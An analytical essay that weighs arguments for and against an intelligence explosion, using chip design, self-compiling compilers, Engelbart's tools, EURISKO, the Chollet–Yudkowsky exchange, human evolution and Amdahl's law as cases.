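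Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost a thousandth of that forty years later. Ten thousand such machines, which by his estimate would match the whole computer science community, would then cost $100 million, and spending $10 million a year on them would lead to the 11-year case. He did not expect an actual infinity, because such a result usually means that the equations stop being valid near that point, but he thought at least a hundredfold growth in the 11 years very likely. He admitted that the steady fall in price had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and that we could only have faith that more would be discovered.

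Ord lists several ways the real chip industry departed from the model: the growing amounts of labour and capital that Moore's law has required, the physical limits on computing, and the time it takes to produce a new generation of chips. We can roughly estimate how much some of these matter by adding them to his simple version. At 6.8% a year, research effort takes a little over forty years, or about 21 doublings, to rise 18-fold, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. The table shows how many years each doubling would then take if machines did all the research and their speed doubled every time. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes a year of research and a year of manufacturing, and that only the research speeds up.

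| Doubling | Same research each time | 15% more research each time | Twice the research each time | Same research, plus a year of manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1.15 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 0.66 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 4th | 0.25 | 0.38 | 2 | 1.13 |
| 10th | 0.004 | 0.014 | 2 | 1.002 |
| All ten | 4.0 | 4.7 | 20 | 12.0 |

If difficulty rises at the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured, it hardly matters. The doublings still speed up, and the singularity moves from four years to a little under five. Research would have to become about twice as hard with every doubling, as in the sceptics' simpler account, to hold the doubling time constant. Manufacturing makes more difference. With a fixed year of it, the doubling time can never fall below a year, so progress ends up about twice as fast as it began and stays there. (Ord proves more generally that a finite-time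 singularity requires a generation time that shrinks towards zero quickly enough.)

The figures sceptics cite as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore do not show that a closed loop in chip research would die out. In the real industry people did the research, and their number grew 18-fold while chips became about two million times denser. Solomonoff's main condition, a research community that grows with the computing power it produces, never held, so the history of Moore's law does not refute his model. But it does give good reason to doubt that the loop he described could have continued for long, because factories would have remained slow and expensive even if machines had done the research.

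Ord recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the model still produces a singularity with slower improvement than repeated doubling. If the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times and the fourth sixteen times, the design times still add up to a finite total. If they are only two, three and four times as fast, the total grows without limit and no singularity occurs.

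Yudkowsky used a similar model to distinguish using computers from running on them. He imagined that Intel's engineers, and everyone else in the economy, were software running on the chips they produced. If these engineers received chips six doublings ahead of their own, they would do everything 64 times as fast by an outside clock, whereas he expected the human engineers with the sealed boxes to gain about a month in eighteen. Engineers running a thousand times as fast could finish ten years of hard work on a breakthrough in less than four days.

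Yudkowsky did not consider his model realistic, and Hanson objected that it left out the usual elements of even the simplest theories of economic growth. Yudkowsky had to assume that robots and sensors would speed up along with the engineers. Otherwise, ten years of experiments and factory building would still take close to ten years, however quickly the engineers could think between results.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later turned to brain research, also objects that a computer able to design faster computers would still meet limits on how fast computers can be, and would only reach them sooner. This rules out endless growth, which Solomonoff and Ord do not expect either. How much the objection matters beyond that depends on how far away the limits are. If chips are already close to them, machine designers would have little left to improve. If computers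 could still become a million times faster, and machines achieved this in five years instead of the forty that Moore's law would take, that would count as explosive by Good's definition, even though the growth then stopped.

### A compiler that compiles itself

It ought to be easier for software tools to improve their successors than for hardware, because new software doesn't have to be manufactured. A compiler translates the code people write into machine code. Since a compiler is also a program, people can run an optimising compiler on its own source code.

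The science fiction writer Ted Chiang uses this example against the intelligence explosion in his 2021 essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. The procedure goes like this:

1. Programmers write a new optimising compiler and translate it with an old, poor one. The result produces fast code, but is itself slow.
2. They run this slow version on the compiler's source code. The result produces the same fast code as before and now runs fast too.
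3. They run the fast version on the same source code. It produces an exact copy of itself.

The compiler gets faster once and then stops improving, because the slow and fast versions follow the same rules. For it to improve further, someone has to think of a new optimisation and add it to the source code. For decades only people did this, though AI systems have begun to share this work.

Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2008, in a debate with Hanson later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), but he noticed an exception. Suppose a compiler has more possible optimisations to try than it has time for, and keeps whatever it has found when time runs out. A faster version would try more of them and produce a better result. If the first round makes the compiler 20% faster, the second version can do 20% more optimising in the same time, which makes its product 24% faster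 than the original (1.2 × 20 = 24). The next round gives 24.8%, and the gains approach 25%.

The gains here are 20 points, then 4, then 0.8, each a fifth of the one before. The outcome depends on that fraction. With a first gain of 50%, each further gain would be half the previous one and the compiler would end up twice as fast. With a first gain of 100% or more, the gains would not shrink and there would be no limit. This assumes that the benefit is proportional to the time spent optimising, which Yudkowsky himself called unrealistic, and real compilers run out of useful optimisations.

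He compared the ordinary compiler to a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year. The man has used his earnings to increase them, but he now gets $100,500 every year and the gain does not compound.

Chiang's example thus refutes the idea that a program must keep improving once people apply it to itself. Kristian Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang makes the broader claim that an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more closely we examine its hidden assumptions. The compiler gives only limited support to this claim. An optimising compiler must preserve what a program does, so when it works on itself it preserves its own method of finding optimisations, which would have to change for it to keep improving. A programmer working on the compiler can change that method, and so could a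 machine able to do the programmer's job.

### Engelbart and the UberTool

Douglas Engelbart tried to build a feedback loop that included people, in which his team would build tools that helped it build better tools. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed using computers to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems. In a passage reproduced in Michael Nielsen's slides (2015), Engelbart describes a whole way of working that combines hunches and trial and error with powerful concepts, good notation and electronic aids, rather than "isolated clever tricks".

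In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

Hanson brought up this history in the debate after describing UberTool, an imaginary company that has found a set of tools unusually useful for improving one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself and uses each round of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that groups of tools do sometimes improve one another rapidly, but that these bursts usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world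 economy.

Hanson knew of no one who had come closer to carrying out the UberTool plan than Engelbart, who understood earlier than almost anyone how computers could improve computer tools, and had a skilled team working on it for years. Yet the tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software by travelling forward in time would have helped Engelbart much. He asked why, if the UberTool plan is not credible, we should believe that a small team of AI minds could improve itself and take over the world.

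Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools affected too little of the work. Cutting and pasting on a screen is better than retyping a page, but most of the labour of writing lies in thinking of good sentences and arguments, which the software does not help with. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour consists of working the typewriter, the 20% improvement he expected would be only 2%. Inventing better software also consists mostly of thinking that the tools do not help with. Yudkowsky added that things would have been different if every mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

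A small team also makes very little of the technology it uses. If it produces 1% of the advances it relies on and becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by half a percent. Engelbart depended on other companies for chips and electricity and on other programmers for most advances in software. His tools could speed up their work only if he shared the tools, and then his team would lose its lead. His inventions eventually spread, but as part of the ordinary growth of the computer industry.

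Hanson questioned Yudkowsky's suggestion that a computer gives people about a 10% advantage. He asked whether Yudkowsky believed that an office worker with modern software was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better software. He also asked why only changes to the mind itself should count as recursive, when so many other inventions have made further inventions easier. Yudkowsky replied that office work was irrelevant, since only gains that people use to make better tools can compound. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

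Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky measured anything, and their percentages are illustrations. But their explanations of Engelbart's failure are compatible. His self-improvement loop was partial, and most of what it lacked was other people's work. They disagreed about whether an AI would be in the same position. If progress in AI also depends on thousands of small insights from a large community, a single system that improves itself would soon fall behind the rest of the field. Yudkowsky thought that a tool that was itself a mind could take over more and more of that community's work. Engelbart's experience supports Hanson's view that small contributions matter, but it doesn't show whether a machine could supply them, because none of his tools could have insights.

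### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, came closer to having insights of its own. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases", and it could also try to improve them. Some heuristics suggested new ones and could be applied to any heuristic in the program, including each other. In this way, EURISKO derived "investigate cases close to extremes" from "investigate extreme cases".

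This was hard because most changes to a program break it. According to Yudkowsky in his debate with Hanson, Lenat said that most of the conceptual effort went into finding a way to write the heuristics so they could usefully modify themselves without always breaking.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which it designed fleets of spaceships. It became champion without having fought a human opponent before. Lenat also used it to design integrated circuits.

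Even so, Lenat eventually could not get EURISKO to improve any further. Its improvements to itself did not lead to enough further improvements, even though he helped by weeding out poor heuristics. Solomonoff, writing while the work was still going on, reported that EURISKO had succeeded in several problem areas but that Lenat had not been able to get it to devise good heuristics for itself. An earlier program, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, had also failed to improve its own methods.

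EURISKO did much of its research itself, but the improvements stopped coming, whereas chip design kept improving for decades with people doing the research. This counts against the view that closing the self-improvement loop is enough for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, who expects self-improving AI to be explosive under the right conditions, considered EURISKO's loop more closed than any before it because the program could change even the rules by which it changed its rules.

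EURISKO's failure did not surprise Yudkowsky, because the program did not start with anything like human intelligence and changed itself either blindly, as evolution does, or by following simple rules. Without an abstract understanding of its own workings, it could not identify which changes were worth trying, so it searched an enormous number of possibilities very slowly. On this view, its failure is little evidence of what a program could do if it understood its own design as well as Lenat understood EURISKO's.

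Hanson complained that this ignored Lenat's own theory of what had gone wrong, which Hanson found quite plausible. Lenat had acted on that theory by starting Cyc, a long-running project to give computers a large store of common-sense knowledge. If Lenat was right, a program needs to know a great deal about the world before it can improve itself for long, and much of that knowledge has to come from outside its own self-improvement process.

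## Human minds, science and civilisation as cases of self-improvement

People also get most of their knowledge from outside themselves. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, built a general case against the intelligence explosion on this fact in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that science and civilisation have been improving their own tools for thousands of years, and that this has produced steady progress and no explosion. Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.)

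### Whether intelligence can be general

Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He adds that every intelligence we know is specialised for the life of its own species, whether octopus or human. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and notes that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. He concludes that no one can make a mind arbitrarily more intelligent by improving the brain alone, any more than a factory can raise its output by speeding up one conveyor belt.

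The theorem does not support this conclusion, because most of the problems it averages over come from imaginary worlds without any patterns. Yudkowsky gives the example of a biased coin. Suppose a specialised program always gives heads a 73% chance. A second program starts at 50% and, after M heads and N tails, estimates the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), using Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, then after 73 heads in 100 flips the second program's estimate is 72.5%, almost as good as the specialised program's. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, then after 7 heads in 100 flips the second program's estimate is about 8%, while the specialised program's is still 73%.

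So one learner can be more general than another and lose very little by it, as long as the world has patterns to learn. A critic in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform people in this universe, so it wouldn't matter if it were helpless in a random one. Yudkowsky's reply succeeds here. If the theorem ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would also rule out people being more generally capable than octopuses, but people are more generally capable, as the Moon landings show.

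Chollet's point about surroundings is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky agrees that every learner needs some experience, but objects that Chollet gives no argument that it needs enough to slow things down a lot. He cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, could play as many games as it needed inside a computer, and got a clear result at the end of each one. A machine designing a better AI has to build and test its candidates, and it may take weeks to find out whether a change helped. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that the need for experience isn't always a serious limit, but it could still be one in AI research.

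### What exceptional people achieve

Chollet next argues that if the brain were the deciding factor, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems others thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. He says that in practice they don't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, answered by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein.

Yudkowsky's own answer is that all human brains are nearly the same, because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a mental ability needed ten separate genetic parts and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts, so almost everyone must have any complex machinery found in the human brain. Einstein differed from his neighbours only in details, so comparing him with them can't show what a brain a hundred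 times larger or a million times faster could do. Similarly, no one could have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzee that primates would never build a rocket.

This defeats Chollet's argument as a claim about the limits of intelligence. It helps defenders less if they rely on Chalmers's induction, which starts with a machine only slightly more intelligent than people. The narrow range of human ability is a reasonable place to look for evidence about that first step, and the evidence there is mixed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky observes that von Neumann's brain was not even twice the usual size, yet he did far more than twice as much science as the average person of his time. Small differences between brains can evidently make a large difference to what people discover. But von Neumann had no way to turn his discoveries into a better brain, so we can't learn from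 his career whether such gains compound.

Chollet also conflates technical success with worldly success. An intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at designing machines. Wealth and power depend on many things besides intelligence, including whether a person wants them, so a brilliant mathematician who leads a quiet life is not evidence against Good's argument.

### Brains and the civilisation around them

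Most of Chollet's case rests on his claim that human intelligence lies mainly outside the brain, in language, books, institutions and tools. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have had little to work on. No individual today could build a human-level AI from scratch. If one is ever built, it will be the work of civilisation as a whole over a long period. Chollet infers that such an AI would be no more able than any of us to build its successor.

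Chollet's inference needs a further premise, which Yudkowsky spells out: once civilisation has put great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a counterexample, and AlphaGo Zero is another. People built both machines using what civilisation had taught them, and the machines then outdid civilisation at chess and Go. An AI that outdid civilisation at AI design would also be a product of civilisation, as Chollet's account requires, but it would contradict his conclusion.

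Yudkowsky's other example is less convincing. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players coordinated the team. Kasparov won after four months, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently when they can communicate only in words. He later added a note that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, while the team had no access to his thinking. The team also played much better than its best members could have played alone, which is what Chollet would expect.

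Chollet goes further and claims that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose minds run a thousand times faster while their computers stay the same. He guesses that progress would be about 50 times faster. If their mix of work didn't change, that would be possible only if researchers now spend 98% of their time thinking and 2% waiting for computers, which seems too optimistic for a field that depends on long experiments. Yudkowsky expects them to switch to smaller, quicker experiments instead. Even if his guess is ten times too high, progress would be five times as fast, so he is right that brains are one of the bottlenecks. Neither he nor Chollet had measurements of how much the other bottlenecks matter.

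### Why science has not run away

Chollet considers science perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Scientists use discoveries to make better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he argued in a 2012 essay, *The Singularity Is Not Coming*, that scientific progress had been linear although the resources going into it had grown exponentially. In 2017 he added that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920.

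Chollet's explanation is that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In *François Chollet*, an AI Podcast interview, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but says this typically doesn't lead to an explosion because no system exists in isolation. As scientific knowledge grows, each researcher has to train longer and specialise more narrowly.

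Chollet generalises this into a law that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, which is false. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. Money invested at compound interest also grows exponentially, and personal investing is one of Chollet's own examples of a self-improving system. Growth at a steady percentage is faster than linear, though it is not runaway growth.

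Whether scientific progress is linear also depends on the unit. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially, while the number of doublings grew linearly. There is no agreed unit for discoveries in physics, so Chollet's comparison of the two half-centuries rests on his judgement of how important the discoveries were.

Yudkowsky nevertheless shares that judgement about recent science. He thinks there was no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. The two men disagree about the cause, and whether science is a good guide to AI depends on which of them is right. If problems are getting harder, or if each discovery depends on the one before it, then a large population of machine researchers would run into the same difficulty, as Yudkowsky concedes. Machines might avoid the difficulty if it comes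 from the way people do science.

Yudkowsky favours the second explanation. Every new scientist has to spend years learning what others already know, and can pass on ideas only through speech and writing. Established scientists may resist a new theory until they retire. He also suspects that an organisation has room for only a few people who feel that their work could matter, which would explain why a start-up of ten can seem as inventive as a company of ten thousand. He admits that the sociology of science is not his field and offers these ideas as guesses.

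Yudkowsky's own example of Intel points the other way. The company spent about 17% of its sales on research, so it could have afforded, with some difficulty, to hire twice as many researchers. It had strong commercial reasons to do so if this would have produced new chips twice as fast. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on other discoveries that nobody had yet made. That obstacle comes from the research problem itself, not from university bureaucracy. Bloom and colleagues measured the rise in research effort per doubling in the same industry. Machines could still make a sequence of discoveries faster than people where the steps consist of thinking, but Chollet's bottlenecks remain where the steps consist of building and testing. Those bottlenecks are the part of Chollet's essay that best survives the MIRI reply.

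### From an IQ of 300 to 350

Chiang, whose compiler example came up earlier, also argues from human intelligence. For an explosion to happen, he says, a person with an IQ of 300 would have to be able to work out how to raise someone else's IQ from 300 to 350. He sees no reason to believe intelligence works this way. Intelligent people have existed for a long time, and none of them knows how to turn a person of average ability into a genius.

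The numbers in the example have no clear meaning. An IQ score compares a person with other people, on a scale where the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A score of 300 would be more than thirteen standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare with. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on ranking all minds on a single scale, and argues that excellent performance on an IQ test does not guarantee broad ability in an AI. The same difficulty applies to Chalmers's sequence of 100, 110 and 121, but not to the version of his argument that needs only a narrower ability such as programming.

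The blog post *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* objects that Chiang chose a large step to make the idea sound absurd. Going from an IQ of 300 to 301 is easier to imagine, and fifty such steps lead to 350. But small steps only help if someone knows how to take one, and Chiang argues that nobody knows how.

The better objection is that a program is much easier to modify than a brain. Its developers can save a copy, change one component, run both versions on the same tasks, and keep whichever does better. They can also try many changes at once on different copies. Surgeons can't do any of this with a person, so our inability to raise one another's IQ is weak evidence about whether a machine could improve its own code.

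Being able to edit a program does not mean knowing what to edit, as EURISKO's history illustrates. A modern neural network consists of billions of numbers set by training, and reading them does not reveal which ones to change. Chiang anticipates the answer that people could make a system more intelligent without understanding it, but he doubts that AI programs have hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone could turn. The blogger replies that they have at least one, which is compute. Developers have repeatedly made language models more capable by training larger ones on more hardware, without understanding the resulting networks, so Chiang was wrong to dismiss this possibility. But more hardware is an outside input that somebody has to pay for, so this progress is not yet runaway self-improvement, which would require the machines to find ways of getting more from the hardware they already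 have.

Chiang also considers speed. He compares running a program as capable as an average human programmer a hundred times faster for a year to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with a single programming task. We would not expect that person to revolutionise computer science. In 2013, Yudkowsky had imagined a whole human civilisation running at high speed in a box with a slow internet connection. His picture fits software better, because the owners of one capable program can run thousands of copies, set them to work on different problems and let them read one another's results.

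The ability to copy a program also bears on Chiang's main conclusion, which Brain Networks Laboratory's *Why AI cannot make themselves smarter?* (2021) reproduces. Chiang observes that we are no more intelligent than our ancestors but have better cognitive tools, such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates, which help us invent still better ones. He says recursive self-improvement takes place "not at the level of individuals but at the level ...". This is plausible as history, but if a large group of people can improve itself by sharing tools and ideas, a large group of programs might too. Chiang's argument therefore counts much less against a population of programs than against a single program thinking alone.

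Ten thousand copies of the same average programmer would still lack the variety of a civilisation, whose members differ in training, temperament and interests, so they would tend to make the same mistakes and overlook the same ideas. They would also depend on the outside world for chips, electricity and any experiments they could not run on a computer. These limits could make self-improvement slow, but they don't mean that only human beings can do it.

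### The argument from brain size

Defenders of the argument also cite human evolution. According to Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, the brains of our ancestors and their close relatives more than tripled in size in the last few million years. Human brains are now about four times the size of chimpanzees', and humans have achieved far more. Defenders argue that if a modest change in the brain can take a species from making stone tools to landing on the Moon, a modest improvement to an AI might have equally dramatic effects.

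Yudkowsky is more careful. He says that the fourfold difference in brain size alone "tells us very little", because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably lies in how their brains work. If enlarging the brain were enough, evolution could have done it quickly. He draws two narrower conclusions, the first being that large gains in intelligence don't always require huge increases in hardware. This counts against the rule, which some sceptics drew from chips and chess, that each further gain takes ever more resources, since the fossil record shows no hundredfold growth in brain size.

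Yudkowsky also infers that better brain design made additional brain tissue more valuable. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscles or the immune system. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with less energy, and extra thinking were of little further use, evolution would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go elsewhere. Instead, brains grew as they became more efficient. Economists know the same effect from lighting. When lamps become cheaper to run, people may buy so much more light that they spend more in total.

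The argument shows that returns did not collapse during this period, but not how large they were. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring, so it can favour a larger brain that helps its owner win allies or mates, even if that brain isn't much better at solving problems. Brains may also have stopped growing for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as the difficulty of giving birth to babies with large heads. Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

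He then asks what happens if a mind takes over the work of natural selection. Let *W* be the total amount of selection for better brains up to some date, and *I* the intelligence that has resulted. Natural selection adds to *W* at a more or less steady rate. Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as showing that *I* grew in proportion to *W*, or somewhat faster, since the later stages of human evolution did not take longer than the earlier ones. In an AI that improves itself, *I* would determine how quickly *W* grows:

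d*W*/d*t* = *I*.

If *I* is proportional to *W*, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. The doubling time shrinks only if *I* grows faster than *W*, for example as *W*^1.5. Yudkowsky concedes that the apparent acceleration in the fossil record may have another cause, because selection for intelligence probably became stronger as our ancestors came to depend more on their brains. His evidence alone therefore supports gains that compound at a steady percentage. A percentage that keeps rising would require something more, such as improvements that also make the AI faster or let it use more computers.

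### What evolution and culture leave open

The calculation also assumes that a problem is about as difficult for an engineer as for natural selection. Yudkowsky expects it to be easier for the engineer. A mutation that gives its carriers 3% more offspring has only about a 6% chance of spreading, and in a population of 500,000 it needs about 875 generations to reach everyone. Natural selection also cannot plan ahead. It has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless, whereas an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work towards it.

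This is a reason to think that people could build human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did, but it doesn't follow that they would see a sudden leap like the one from apes to humans. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues against expecting such a leap. He contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration of AI development. His objection to the example of chimpanzees, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is that evolution was not selecting them for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. A few simple changes that selection had never favoured could therefore make an ape much better at these things. AI developers try to make their systems useful from the beginning, so they should find most of the simple improvements as they go.

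A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* replies that the simple changes evidently existed, and that the question is whether people will reliably find them. They might not, because inventors sometimes overlook easy ideas for decades. Christiano's argument makes a sudden leap less likely but does not rule it out, and it is not an argument against acceleration, which he expected.

Critics also question whether better brains account for most of the difference between people and chimpanzees. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) traces human intelligence to cultural evolution, in which groups accumulate skills and ideas over many generations, and to institutions such as science and law that help groups reason well. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), this view predicts that large, well-connected populations should accumulate know-how faster.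 As evidence, Joseph Henrich cites studies that compared traditional tools on islands of different sizes in Polynesia and Oceania. If he is right, a lone human with no culture would not be very impressive, and much of our advantage comes from a single change, the ability to learn from one another so well that knowledge builds up.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope also rejects the inference from human evolution to a sudden jump in AI abilities. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed or wrote, so the fastest progress in human history came long after the change in the brain. AI also starts from a different position, because a language model already learns from a large share of what people have written and cannot get the benefit of that knowledge a second time.

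In response to this objection, Yudkowsky agrees that sharing knowledge was a threshold our species could cross only once, but doubts that brains and culture can be separated so neatly. He thinks that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly between brains would still not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also suggests that people may be only slightly past the threshold. We pass on knowledge slowly and with many errors, and a machine that could copy entire skills might gain much more. But going from no shared knowledge to a little may be worth far more than going from a little to a lot. He finds nothing in the historical record to decide between these possibilities.

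The gap between humans and chimpanzees is poor evidence for how much an AI would gain from a better design, because part of the gap comes from brains and part from culture, and nobody knows the proportions. The gap does show that intelligence had not already reached its limit in apes.

### Minds that stayed the same

Civilisation and human evolution are both cases of what Yudkowsky in 2002 called weak self-improvement. Farming, science and computing did not let anyone enlarge a brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite its basic methods, and apes did not get better at designing apes as they became cleverer. So neither side can cite these cases as examples of the designing mind itself improving. Chollet counts civilisation as a whole as the designer, so for him an AI would be one more tool in that system. For Yudkowsky, it would be the first tool able to take over the part of the work that had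 always needed a human brain.

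## What the absence of a past runaway shows

Chips, compilers, science and the world economy have all improved the means by which they improve, and sceptics draw a general lesson from them. Their argument about von Neumann's machines concluded only that a machine better than its makers need not start a runaway. The general argument goes further:

1. Many processes have improved their own means of improvement.
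2. None of them ran away.
3. AI systems that do AI research would be another process of this kind.
4. So they probably will not run away either.

This argument is an induction, so its strength depends on how many independent cases there are and how closely they resemble the new one. Few published critics rely on it alone. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts their criticisms into doubts about the assumed growth, proposed bottlenecks, limits on self-improvement, and complaints about how people argue for catastrophic risk. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Chollet also appeals to constraints and diminishing returns. Critics like him use history to show that the obstacles are real. But an obstacle that held back earlier processes is evidence against an AI runaway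 only if it would remain when machines do the research, so we need to know why the earlier processes did not run away.

### Whether nothing has ever run away

Over the very long run, humanity comes close to being an exception. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the human population's growth rate over the last million years had been roughly proportional to its size at the time. A population growing by 0.1% a year doubles in about 700 years. On Kremer's pattern, it then grows by 0.2% a year and doubles again in 350. More people had more ideas, and better technology could feed more people, so the growth rate rose because of earlier growth. While this lasted, it fitted the definition of a runaway. It ended in the 1960s, when world population growth peaked at about 2% a year. The rate has since fallen by more than half.

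Hanson reads the same history as long periods of steady growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he listed four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From this pattern, he expected the next jump to take a few years at most and to leave the world economy doubling in a week to a month, compared with about fifteen years now. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue roughly as before.

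So people who take the whole of history as their guide should expect an enormous acceleration. They can conclude that nothing unusual will happen only if they start the record much later, for instance with the first computers. The second premise also depends on whose point of view we take. Yudkowsky remarked in the debate that humanity's growth is already explosive compared with the rest of the biosphere, though it doesn't seem ridiculously fast to us. We can safely claim only a narrower version of the premise, that no technology has run away within a few years or decades.

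### Sixty years without a case

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, applies the argument to AI alone. He writes that in the sixty years since Good's paper there had been "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. No system had kept improving itself without human help. Experiments aimed at this had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. People had devised every major advance in the design of AI models between 2023 and 2025. He concludes that this record should lower the probability we assign to a catastrophe in the near future.

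Defenders of Good's argument could accept most of these facts, at least up to November 2025, when El Louadi was writing. But some of El Louadi's evidence is poor. His strongest quotation, that the hypothesis "appears irrelevant under current training regimes", comes from what he calls an exhaustive review by "McKenzie et al. (2025)", but his reference list does not include it. He also attributes to Good the words "far beyond the human level in all respects", which do not appear in Good's famous passage as Yudkowsky and Ord quote it.

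One of El Louadi's graphs contrasts a smooth "observed" line with the sharp upward curves that he says Good's theory predicts. He calculated the "observed" line from the growth in training compute rather than from measured results. To do this he used a scaling law, a formula that relates compute to expected performance. The formula is smooth, so the line would have looked smooth whether or not AI systems had begun to speed up their own development.

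A second graph compares yearly spending on research with gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Research may well have become less productive, but this test can't show that, because gains had to shrink once the best models were scoring around 90% out of a possible 100%.

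El Louadi also describes the sixty years as a "concerted effort" to produce an intelligence explosion. But very few researchers worked on self-improving AI for most of that time, so the period was not a failed sixty-year experiment. His most relevant evidence is that people chose the goals, data and methods at every stage. If so, nobody had yet tried the process Good described, and defenders of the argument make this point in reply to sceptics.

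### Why a partial loop gains so little

The reply is that every feedback loop in the record was partial, because people still did some of the work. We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose machines take over a share *f* of the work and do it *s* times as fast as people, while the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take a year now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* years, so the work as a whole runs faster by a factor of

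1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If machines do 90% of a one-year project a thousand times as fast as people, their part takes 0.0009 of a year and the rest still takes 0.1 of a year, so the whole project runs about 9.9 times as fast. The table shows how the result depends on the machines' share of the work and their speed.

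| Share automated | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 1,000 times as fast | Machines infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

The first row matches the earlier example of computers that took over only the calculations. The largest gains come from automating the last tenth of the work. If machines are a thousand times as fast as people, going from 90% to 99% automation speeds up the work about nine times, and automating the last 1% speeds it up another eleven times. We should therefore expect a long record of modest gains from partial loops even if a closed loop would be explosive.

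But sceptics can also use the formula. The last tenth of the work may be the hardest to automate, and until machines can do it, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold, however fast they do the rest. Some of that tenth may be waiting for experiments or factories rather than human work, so some steps can still run at their old speed even in a closed loop.

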